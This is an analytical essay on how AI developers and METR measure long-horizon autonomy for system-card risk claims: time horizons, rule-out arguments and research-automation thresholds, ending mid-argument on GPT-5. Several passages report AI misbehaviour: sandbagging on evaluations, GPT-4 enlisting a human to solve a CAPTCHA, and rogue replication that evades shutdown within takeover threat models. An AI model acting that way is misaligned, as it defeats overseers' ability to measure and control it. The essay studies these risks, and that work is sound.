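# Long-run autonomy evidence in AI system cards and the capability claims it supports

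## What system cards claim about autonomy and how evidence can support it

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, which some companies call a model card. In it, the company reports what the model can do, how it tested the model for dangers, and what it concluded about the risk. One recurring topic is autonomy, meaning how well the model works alone on long tasks. A model that could do AI research unaided might speed up the development of its successors, and one that could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish could be used by attackers who lack the skills to do it themselves. Developers therefore set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, that require stronger safeguards. They use the card to state whether the new model has reached them.

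In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic stated in July 2026 that the model is "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones". This is a negative claim about performance in a job, which is much harder to observe than a test score. Anthropic relies mostly on the experience of staff who had used the model in their daily work, and adds that it saw no lasting doubling in the pace of its progress caused by AI. Its research tests give the claim little support, because Anthropic chose them so that failing would show a model to be far from the threshold, and Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two.

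Test scores also need careful interpretation before they can support a claim, because they always reflect both the model and its harness. A language model only produces text. The harness is the software that lets it act, by giving it tools and memory and feeding back the results of each step so that it can take another turn. Opus 5's score changed slightly with the harness when Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The model captured an average of 9.62 of 16 possible flags with one uninterrupted attempt per try, and 10.14 with a harness that prompted it to keep trying whenever it stopped early. Adjusting the harness in this way is part of what researchers call elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance before concluding that it cannot do something.

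### Three quantities behind "long-horizon"

People use "long-horizon" for at least three quantities, and a model can do well on one of them and badly on another.

Task length can be measured in the hours a skilled human would need. Anthropic expresses the pass marks of its research tests this way. In one test, the model has to make a kernel, a small program that runs on AI chips, run as fast as possible. A 300-fold speed-up counts as the equivalent of 40 hours of human effort, and Opus 5 reached 449-fold. The evaluation organisation METR publishes a figure called the time horizon, which is also measured in human working time. It is the length of task that a model is estimated to complete with a stated probability, usually 50 percent.

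Run length, by contrast, is the clock time for which an agent keeps working, and it depends heavily on the budget testers allow. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic had an early version of it plan a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design thirty proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related one. One of the two runs delivered nothing and produced no output for its last eight hours. A day-long run is therefore not evidence that a model can do a day's work. A model may also finish in minutes a task that would take a person a week.

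Evidence of autonomy also depends on how much humans helped. If staff choose the problem, check the intermediate results and correct the model when it strays, the model can contribute to projects that last for months, but this doesn't show that it could do them alone. Scripted help is a borderline case. The ExploitBench harness prompted Opus 5 to keep going, as a supervisor would have done, but no person was present.

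OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's thresholds, combines two of these quantities. It defines "Long-range Autonomy" as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough to realise a serious threat such as a cyberattack, without human direction. The definition does not specify a number of hours, in either human time or clock time. It is close to long-horizon autonomy in the strict sense, which is the ability to complete a long task correctly without human help. A claim that a model cannot replace researchers is a claim about that ability, so a long run proves little for or against it unless one also knows what the run produced and who helped.

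### The inability argument

Engineers in dangerous industries write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced them for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). AI developers have borrowed the idea, and OpenAI counts safety cases among its new processes in its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026).

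The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it lacks the ability to cause the harm. For years this inability argument did most of the work. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that until then its models' own limitations had given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. Take automated AI research, one of the threats in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

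1. An AI system that automated AI research could make capabilities, and every danger that comes with them, grow very quickly.
2. To do that, the system would have to be able to do the work of a company's research staff, or a large part of it.
3. Nobody can test this directly before release, so the developer picks smaller tasks that any such system could surely do, for example speeding up the code that trains a model.
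4. The model fails these tasks, although the testers made a serious effort to get the best out of it.
5. It fails by a wide enough margin that better tools, better prompts or a few more months of training would not close the gap.
6. The model therefore lacks the ability in step 2, and the safeguards meant for that threat are not yet due.

The inference from step 3 to step 6 works in only one direction. If every system that could replace researchers could also speed up training code, then a system that cannot speed up training code cannot replace researchers. Success at the task proves much less, because the job involves many other things. Anthropic therefore called its tasks "rule-out" evaluations, and a statement that a model is below a threshold is a rule-out claim. The tasks stop being useful once models pass them. A test is saturated when models score so high that it neither separates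 them nor sets an upper limit on their ability. Anthropic therefore no longer relies on the scores from most of its suite in its decision about the threshold, though it still reports them for comparison.

Step 4 depends on elicitation, and developers have made mundane mistakes with it. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reviews its first year under the policy and admits that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason step by step before it answers) and best-of-N (taking several answers and keeping the best). The company thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much ability. The model itself may also hold back. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", an ability and tendency to perform differently in a test than in real conditions, among the risks it studies. It proposes either using an elicitation method that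 overcomes sandbagging or replacing the measured score with a cautious upper bound. Calculating such a bound is hard, and the framework's table of risks offers no method.

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, expressed the margin in step 5 as a number. It called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model would have to be safely below the threshold even after considerable further scaling. The company dropped the figure in October 2024. Its evaluators could not confidently predict how much buffer they needed, and in one domain they had not designed their tests to establish a sixfold margin. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* relied on a judgement instead, and allowed a model to be released under the existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The words "not close to" in the Opus 5 card express the same kind of margin, and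 readers cannot check how wide it is.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, object to the whole pattern. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, whereas AI developers tend to present a model as safe because they found no problem with it at release. They also fault a published template for an inability argument about cyberattacks, in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel attack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to explain why that evidence is enough. This second complaint seems to apply to other versions of the argument too, since step 3 is where the reasoning tends to be missing. The comparison with aircraft is a little unfair to inability arguments, though. Nobody designs a model to have a given level of research skill, so no engineering record would show it, and testing is most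 of what a developer has. Feakins and colleagues would answer that developers should start earlier, for instance by changing how a model is trained so that it does not acquire a dangerous ability. That is easier to imagine for knowledge of weapons than for programming skill, which is what customers are paying for.

### Why ruling out is harder than ruling in

Suppose a model completes a task with probability *p* on each try and that the tries are independent. It then fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^10. To be 95 percent confident, testers ask how large *p* can be before ten straight failures become less likely than one in twenty:

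(1 − *p*)^10 = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

Zero successes in ten tries is still compatible with a success rate of about 26 percent, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound. That rate would be a considerable ability, because someone who could run the model ten times and recognise a good result would get at least one 95 percent of the time. Thirty straight failures lower the bound to 9.5 percent, and it takes 299 to lower it below 1 percent.

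Longer tasks cost more per try and so are tried fewer times, and nobody runs a week-long research task 299 times. The evidence is therefore thinnest for the tasks that matter most. In the protein campaign, for example, neither of the two Opus 5 runs delivered the thirty designs. If the runs are treated as independent tries, two failures leave open any success rate up to 78 percent. Anthropic's larger model, Mythos 5, delivered all thirty in its only run. But if the two models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not done these experiments at scale, and it puts more weight on its observation that Opus 5 kept getting stuck checking its own work and did not get round to producing designs. That observation can be more informative to an experienced reader than the tally,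 but it is an interpretation of two runs, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a measured rate.

The calculation also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Ten tries at one task all share that task's peculiarities, so they are weak evidence of how the model would do on another. The bound also applies only to the success rate with the testers' harness, prompts and budget. More tries in a poor harness make the estimate more precise, but no more relevant to what the model could do in a good one.

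A single genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, and no later improvement in elicitation can overturn it. Evaluators still have to check that the answer was not in the training data and that the model did not cheat the scoring. One success in ten attempts is weak evidence of reliability, since it is compatible with a true success rate of only half a percent, but if the success is genuine, it meets a threshold defined by what a model *can* do.

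Once tests of research automation saturate, a developer can neither firmly rule out the capability nor establish it. The developer no longer has the failures that supported ruling it out, and the model's successes are on the smaller tasks of step 3, which do not establish that it could do the job. The developer can then say only that it does not know. OpenAI said this about cyberattacks in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out "critical" capabilities, the highest level in its framework, in its new model Astra. It had placed earlier models one level lower, at "High". Being unable to rule out a capability does not mean that the model has it, but a developer that takes its own threshold seriously has to prepare as though it does.

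### The thresholds for research automation

How strong the evidence must be depends on where the threshold is set. The three largest developers with published frameworks each have a threshold for AI research. Google DeepMind's is in its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version).

| Developer and version | Reached through what the model can do | Reached through the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
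| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Models could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | AI capabilities overall advance at twice the earlier rate, or Anthropic expects them to; automation plausibly explains much of it; still greater acceleration looks likely |
| OpenAI, "High", April 15, 2025 | The effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | No separate test |
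| OpenAI, "Critical", April 15, 2025 | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model can fully automate the work of any team at Google that works on improving AI, at comparable cost | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 |

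The same model could reach one company's threshold and not another's. Anthropic and Google DeepMind set theirs at a twofold speed-up, OpenAI sets its "Critical" threshold at a fivefold speed-up, and each company measures from a different baseline. OpenAI requires stricter security controls at "High" and a halt to further development at "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI calls the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator, and by the time it had lasted several months, the company would have a few new generations of models.

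The forum essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the other half of the definition because OpenAI does not explain what would make a research scientist "superhuman", when existing models already exceed people at many narrow tasks. The essay also points out that in the GPT-5.5 card, outside organisations evaluated biological and cyber risks, but none evaluated self-improvement. The vague threshold would matter less if someone other than the developer decided when a model had reached it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, so its levels may change.

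Anthropic's threshold has already changed considerably. From March 31, 2025, the policy had two levels for AI research, and a model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 replaced the policy on February 24 and set the new threshold at compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

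This is a much higher bar. A model that could do everything a junior researcher does would have crossed the old threshold, but that alone would not be enough to cross the new one. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic writes that the model cannot replace its researchers, "especially relatively senior ones". This leaves some doubt about the junior ones, but under the present policy that doubt has no consequence. The original policy also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis. The current version promises a delay only in particular situations, such as when Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will.

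Readers then found the new wording ambiguous, and on April 2 Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling in the rate of AI capabilities progress, not in its researchers' productivity. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because progress also needs computing power. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold gain in one year.

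A further revision on July 8, sixteen days before the Opus 5 card, settled how to treat a case where AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors, such as a shortage of easy ideas, slow it enough to keep the overall pace level. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a level trend is some reason to expect the trend to stay level. The reasoning holds for that purpose, but it means a company could come to depend on AI for much of its research without any change in the pace of progress. Only the test of full replacement could then detect that dependence. Anthropic says in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, but version 3.4 contains none for research automation.

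## 2023 to 2025: from replication tests to task length

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could replicate on its own. A model that could raise money, rent servers and start new copies of itself might keep running after its developer lost control of it. ARC put GPT-4 in a minimal harness, a loop that ran the model's code and returned the output, and let it reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the system card, ARC found the versions it tested "ineffective at the autonomous replication task".

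In the best-known episode of the test, GPT-4 tried to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA for it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that a researcher was prompting the model, that the researchers had supplied its resources, and that ARC's full report shows heavy human scaffolding. The episode is therefore weak evidence of autonomy. The model's overall failure is somewhat stronger evidence of inability than it looks, because the model invented facts and lost track of its plans even with people helping it. However, the elicitation step of the inability argument was unfinished, because ARC had neither tested the final version of GPT-4 nor fine-tuned it for the task. OpenAI's report states that ARC would need to do both before anyone could judge the released model reliably.

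Later that year, METR's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested agents on a fixed list of twelve tasks chosen to be easier than full replication. The agents completed only the easiest, which showed that they were far from being able to replicate. Kinniment and colleagues did not extend this conclusion to future agents, since a stronger model could be capable of replication.

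OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) uses failed trials as evidence about the model's autonomy. The replication tasks included setting up a proxy for OpenAI's API, as a fraudster might, and loading an open-source language model onto a rented cloud server. GPT-4o completed some of the substeps but none of the tasks in 100 trials. A hundred failures at one task would put the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate at about 3 percent, but OpenAI spread its trials over several tasks. GPT-4o solved 95 percent of the coding questions from OpenAI's research job interview, counting a question as solved if any of 100 tries was right. It failed all ten trials on a selection of METR's machine-learning engineering tasks.

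Failing the tasks was enough to support a rule-out claim in these years because the tasks were much easier than the threat. How far a model fell below the threshold made no practical difference. This changed as agents got better at recovering from their own mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) examines 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and 32 by o1, an OpenAI model released about a year later. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in twelve of its runs, and o1 did so in two. The o1 failures occurred on harder tasks, and half of them came from giving up too early.

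### RE-Bench and the eight-hour task

Once agents could finish longer tasks, evaluators needed to know how their work compared with a person's. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, has seven machine learning research engineering environments, each rated at eight hours of expert work. Each is an optimisation problem, and the agent is scored on how good its result is. One task is to repair a model's embedding, the table that turns pieces of text into numbers, and another is to work out a scaling law from small experiments.

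Kwa and colleagues converted these scores into passes and failures by setting the pass mark at the average score of human experts who had worked for seven to nine hours. The mark would presumably have been lower if the experts had worked for only two hours and higher if they had worked for a week.

Later results show how quickly such a test can stop separating stronger models from weaker ones. METR's current suite keeps five of the environments. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed four of them in 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent of its runs, while its successor, Opus 4.6, passed the same four in 100, 100, 86 and 100 percent. RE-Bench also has only one task length, so if two agents fail every environment, it cannot distinguish one that can do seven hours of human work from one that can do only seven minutes.

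### How METR computes a time horizon

The time horizon solves this problem by covering a wide range of task lengths. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST, a collection of software tasks that METR had already calibrated on humans, supplied 97 tasks of between one minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied its seven. The other 66 were new single-step tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds, which made it possible to include models as weak as GPT-2. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing custom code for graphics chips to make a trading simulation thirty times faster takes eight hours.

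METR then paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR discarded the unsuccessful attempts. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 HCAST tasks without a human time, METR used a researcher's estimate.

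Each AI agent attempted each task about eight times. For every agent, METR fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability *p* of success on a task of length *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* (ln *h* − ln *t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. For each agent, the fit estimates *h*, the task length at which the odds are even (the 50 percent time horizon), and *β*, how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Many tasks come in families of near-duplicates, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of sixteen tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

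On the same curve, the agent succeeds with probability *p* at task length *h* (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*), which is *h* (1/4)^(1/*β*) for 80 percent. In the 2025 paper, 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. Two parameters determine the whole curve, so the 80 percent figure is not an independent measurement, and a change in a model's performance on very long tasks can change it.

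METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. The first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a January note published by METR (2026), Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

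METR is more confident in the trend than in any single value, because unusually easy tasks in the suite would make every model's horizon too long but would hardly change the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (interval 166 to 240 days), rising from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or more, up from 14. This narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. It also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55 percent and lowered that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57 percent, though the models themselves had not changed. With recent models higher and old ones lower, the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the shift mostly to the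 new tasks, which probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

### A worked example: Claude Opus 4.6

METR's March 2026 figures put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes and imply an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, two points that determine the whole curve of success rate against task length.

The odds of success are 4 to 1 for tasks that take 1 hour 10 minutes and 1 to 1 for tasks that take 11 hours 59 minutes. The second length is 10.3 times the first, or 3.36 doublings. The log odds fall from ln 4 = 1.39 to zero between the two lengths, or by 1.39 / 3.36 ≈ 0.41 per doubling. This means that each time the task length doubles, the odds of success shrink by a factor of about 1.5.

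A two-hour task is 2.58 doublings shorter than the horizon, so its log odds of success are 2.58 × 0.41 ≈ 1.07, which is a 74 percent chance. A 40-hour task is 1.74 doublings longer than the horizon, so its log odds are −1.74 × 0.41 ≈ −0.71, which is a 33 percent chance.

| Task length for a skilled human | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 74% |
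| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (extrapolated) | 33% |

On this curve, the success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at twelve hours. A model with a twelve-hour horizon fails about a quarter of two-hour tasks and succeeds at a third of tasks that take a working week. Inferring from the horizon that the model cannot do week-long work therefore contradicts the curve used to calculate the horizon.

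The 33 percent estimate for 40-hour tasks is much less reliable than the 74 percent estimate for two-hour tasks, because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours. METR also tried a fit in which all models share one slope, and it predicted held-out tasks better than the official version did. METR's figures imply that this fit gives Opus 4.6 a 50 percent horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 36 minutes. Predicted success is then 77 percent on two-hour tasks, almost the same as before, but only 21 percent on 40-hour tasks.

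The 50 percent success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how GPT-5 did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retries therefore help less than they would if every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success. With unlimited retries and a perfect checker, GPT-5 would solve about two thirds of these tasks instead of all of them.

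### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He first objects that the tasks are unrealistic, drawing most of his evidence from METR's own paper. A program scores every task, which excludes work whose quality is a matter of judgement. The agent never has to deal with other agents, a single mistake rarely ruins the whole attempt, and the environment doesn't change unless the agent changes it. METR rated its longer tasks on sixteen such "messiness" factors, and no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

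METR accepts most of the facts. Kwa and colleagues reported that models do worse on messier tasks of equal length, but that performance on the messier half was improving at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau. METR's later work found that performance drops substantially when someone judges the result as a whole rather than by an automatic test. In the January note, Kwa argues that this is to be expected because developers train their models extensively on problems that a program can grade, which makes it hard for METR to write gradable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities.

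If clean tasks overstate a model's ability, a model that fails them would very probably fail the messy equivalents too, so a claim that rules out a capability based on that failure is better supported than it appears. Witkin's objection therefore weakens forecasts of mass automation more than it weakens the early inability arguments.

The human times also need qualifying, because METR's professionals started each task without knowing the code. Kwa and colleagues examined a small set of real changes to METR's own software and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' success matched what the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held generally, a twelve-hour task on METR's scale would take an experienced insider between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. The ratio comes from a handful of tasks, but it matters for any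 claim about replacing a company's researchers, because those researchers are insiders.

The horizon also varies by subject. When METR applied the method to other subjects, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar, but those for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success at it, although price should reflect hours of work. Kwa still can't explain the lack of correlation.

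### Few baselines, and tasks in public view

Witkin considers the human times a worse problem than the realism of the tasks. He estimates that METR had about three successful baselines per HCAST task, from people recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. METR paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, but also offered bonuses for finishing quickly, including one for beating everyone else. It is hard to say which incentive was stronger. The new suite does not help much, since METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

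In METR's analysis, 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of the estimates fall within a factor of four. Random errors of this size lengthen the horizons of the strongest models, because many of the tasks that appear longest will have been overestimated. METR tried two corrections on Opus 4.6. Capping every task at eight hours lowers the 50 percent horizons of recent models by 10 to 15 percent. A statistical method that adds more noise, measures the effect and extrapolates backwards lowers the Opus 4.6 figure by 36 percent, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR warns against relying on that figure, because the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

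METR's main defence is that the trend holds despite these problems. Its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, and if every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. This is a good answer to the objection that inaccurate timing produced the exponential growth, unless the errors are concentrated in the long tasks. In that case METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025, a caveat Kwa credits to his colleague Tom Cunningham. The defence is less useful for a developer's rule-out claim, which concerns one model's ability at one time, because a twofold error in the human times would make that model's horizon wrong by a factor of two.

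The small number of tasks is another weakness. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that during 2025 the best models' horizons lay between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks, whose topics were all public. A developer that trained on similar problems could raise its model's horizon without meaning to. In a reply to the post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors explained that METR had built about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

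Witkin also worries about leaked answers, and estimates that around a third of the HCAST tasks in the original suite have solutions online. METR's count for the new suite is lower, at 34 public tasks out of 228. Removing these tasks changes most models' 50 percent horizons by 5 to 10 percent, in either direction. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from removing the RE-Bench environments that it had started to pass. METR believes the scores are genuine because Anthropic told it that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, simple checks found no sign of memorisation, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at optimisation problems.

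That explanation seems plausible, but it does little to ease concern about the result, because a handful of tasks of a type this model happens to be good at accounts for almost five of its twelve hours.

### The 50 percent bar

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argues that METR's 50 percent success level is a low bar. He was responding to commentators who declared that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had exceeded the scale after METR added it to its graph in May 2026. He wrote that the tests would still have plenty of room to measure progress if METR required 80 or 95 percent success, and that unreliability is the technology's main problem.

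METR agrees that a 50 percent horizon does not mean people can hand a model all shorter tasks. Some work is only worth automating at a success rate above 98 percent, particularly when errors are costly and hard to spot. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because it can't measure one. Kwa estimates that this would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2 percent were broken, even a perfect model would score 98 percent, and its measured 99 percent horizon would be zero.

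METR can measure the 80 percent level, which has grown at nearly the same rate as the 50 percent level, but its values are uncertain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) argued that they were off by an order of magnitude. METR's alternative fits raise them by up to 100 percent for recent models.

Marcus has a strong point about employment, because a firm that has to check every result saves much less labour than the horizon suggests. For dangerous capabilities, though, 50 percent may be too high a bar, since an attacker who can retry easily and recognise success might accept a 20 percent success rate. On the Opus 4.6 curve, the 20 percent horizon is about 123 hours, four times the length of the longest task in the suite. An argument that the model lacks a dangerous capability would need data on tasks that long, and METR has none.

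### The shape of the curve

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had penalised steep slopes, a common way to stabilise estimates, which made all the curves a little too shallow. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks in the suite, so a curve that is too shallow reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, with less effect on older ones. The correction was well within the confidence intervals.

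A problem that is harder to fix is that capable models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on short tasks, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. METR showed this by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Part of the 12-hour figure therefore came from failures on easy tasks. METR also fitted a range of other curves to the same data, and for recent models the reasonable ones lowered the 50 percent horizon by up to 35 percent.

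No theory of how models fail favours one of these curves over another. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and describes the logistic form as a convenience. Another formula, in which success falls exponentially with the time humans need, ranked the models in much the same order and gave horizons of similar size. The paper treats the horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark, whose value depends on the human baseline and kind of task chosen, and warns against treating it as a fixed property of the model.

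The most thorough outside check is *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026), which re-analysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, instead used the record of which AI systems solved each task to estimate its difficulty for AI, then fitted a flexible curve from human time to that difficulty.

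The curve is close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for an AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's graph. The new estimates predicted held-out tasks better than the baseline on all twelve measures used. Across the whole data set, as with GPT-5, repeated runs of one model at one task tended to have the same outcome. They all agreed 83 percent of the time, while independent runs would have agreed only about 60 percent of the time.

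Little changes for current models, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest ones. Most of the improvement is for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their rescaled estimates of each model's underlying ability produced a graph almost identical to METR's. They assumed that the tasks are representative and the human times meaningful, so their analysis does not address Witkin's complaints.

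Their result matters most for tasks that METR has yet to write. Nobody predicted the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, and the curve could also be flat, or steep, beyond 30 hours. If it is flat, a model that manages a two-day task might manage a two-week task almost as well, but if it is steep, the 33 percent in the table is far too high. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, and only longer tasks can show whether the curve is flat or steep beyond 30 hours.

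## August 2025 to May 2026: risk arguments that rest on failure at long tasks

In August 2025 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release and used its time horizon as a premise in an argument about catastrophic risk. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 26 minutes. METR concluded that neither GPT-5 nor a somewhat better successor was likely to escape human control or set off runaway progress in AI. That conclusion rests only partly on the test results, because it also depends on judgements about what a dangerous system would need to be able to do and on assurances from OpenAI.

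### GPT-5: from a time horizon to a low risk

METR looked for abilities that an AI system would probably need to contribute to an AI takeover. One is automated AI research, which METR defines as making AI researchers more than ten times as fast as without AI, or otherwise causing a very rapid rise in capabilities. The other is rogue replication, in which a system obtains its own resources and evades attempts to shut it down. ARC had tested GPT-4 for this threat. METR considers the risk of a takeover low if a model can do neither, though it says there may be other routes. Its GPT-5 report also covered a third threat, that a model might sabotage its own developer.

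METR set out much of the reasoning again in November 2025, in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model. Put in order, the argument about GPT-5 goes like this:

1. Automating research or replicating in the wild would take long, complicated work, done reliably and with almost no help.
2. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon is only 2 hours 17 minutes, and it is less reliable still on longer tasks.
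3. The horizon probably overstates what GPT-5 could do in messier real settings.
4. The measurement is not far too low for some other reason. A better harness would not have multiplied the score, and GPT-5 did not fail on purpose.
5. A successor that improves on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 improved on o3, with no important change in its architecture or in the tools and access it has, would still fall short.

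Step 1 is hard to quantify. In the November report, METR does not say at what horizon either threat would begin, but it treats 20 hours as too short for both. To reach even that level, GPT-5's horizon would have had to grow almost ninefold, or a little over three doublings. This would take about a year at one doubling every four months, the faster of the two rates METR used for comparison. The margin was wide on METR's own scale, but nobody has timed a skilled person doing what a replicating agent would have to do, so how far 20 hours is from real danger is a matter of judgement.

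METR reasoned that, in at least some areas, a person who reviews, corrects and tries to understand an AI's code in detail spends more than a tenth of the time it would have taken to write it. Work in those areas would therefore speed up less than tenfold even if the AI wrote the code instantly. A tenfold acceleration needs agents whose work people barely have to check, which rules out an agent that fails half of its 20-hour tasks. METR also reasoned that a replicating agent would face fraud-prevention teams and the police, so it would need to be much more reliable than a 50 percent horizon implies.

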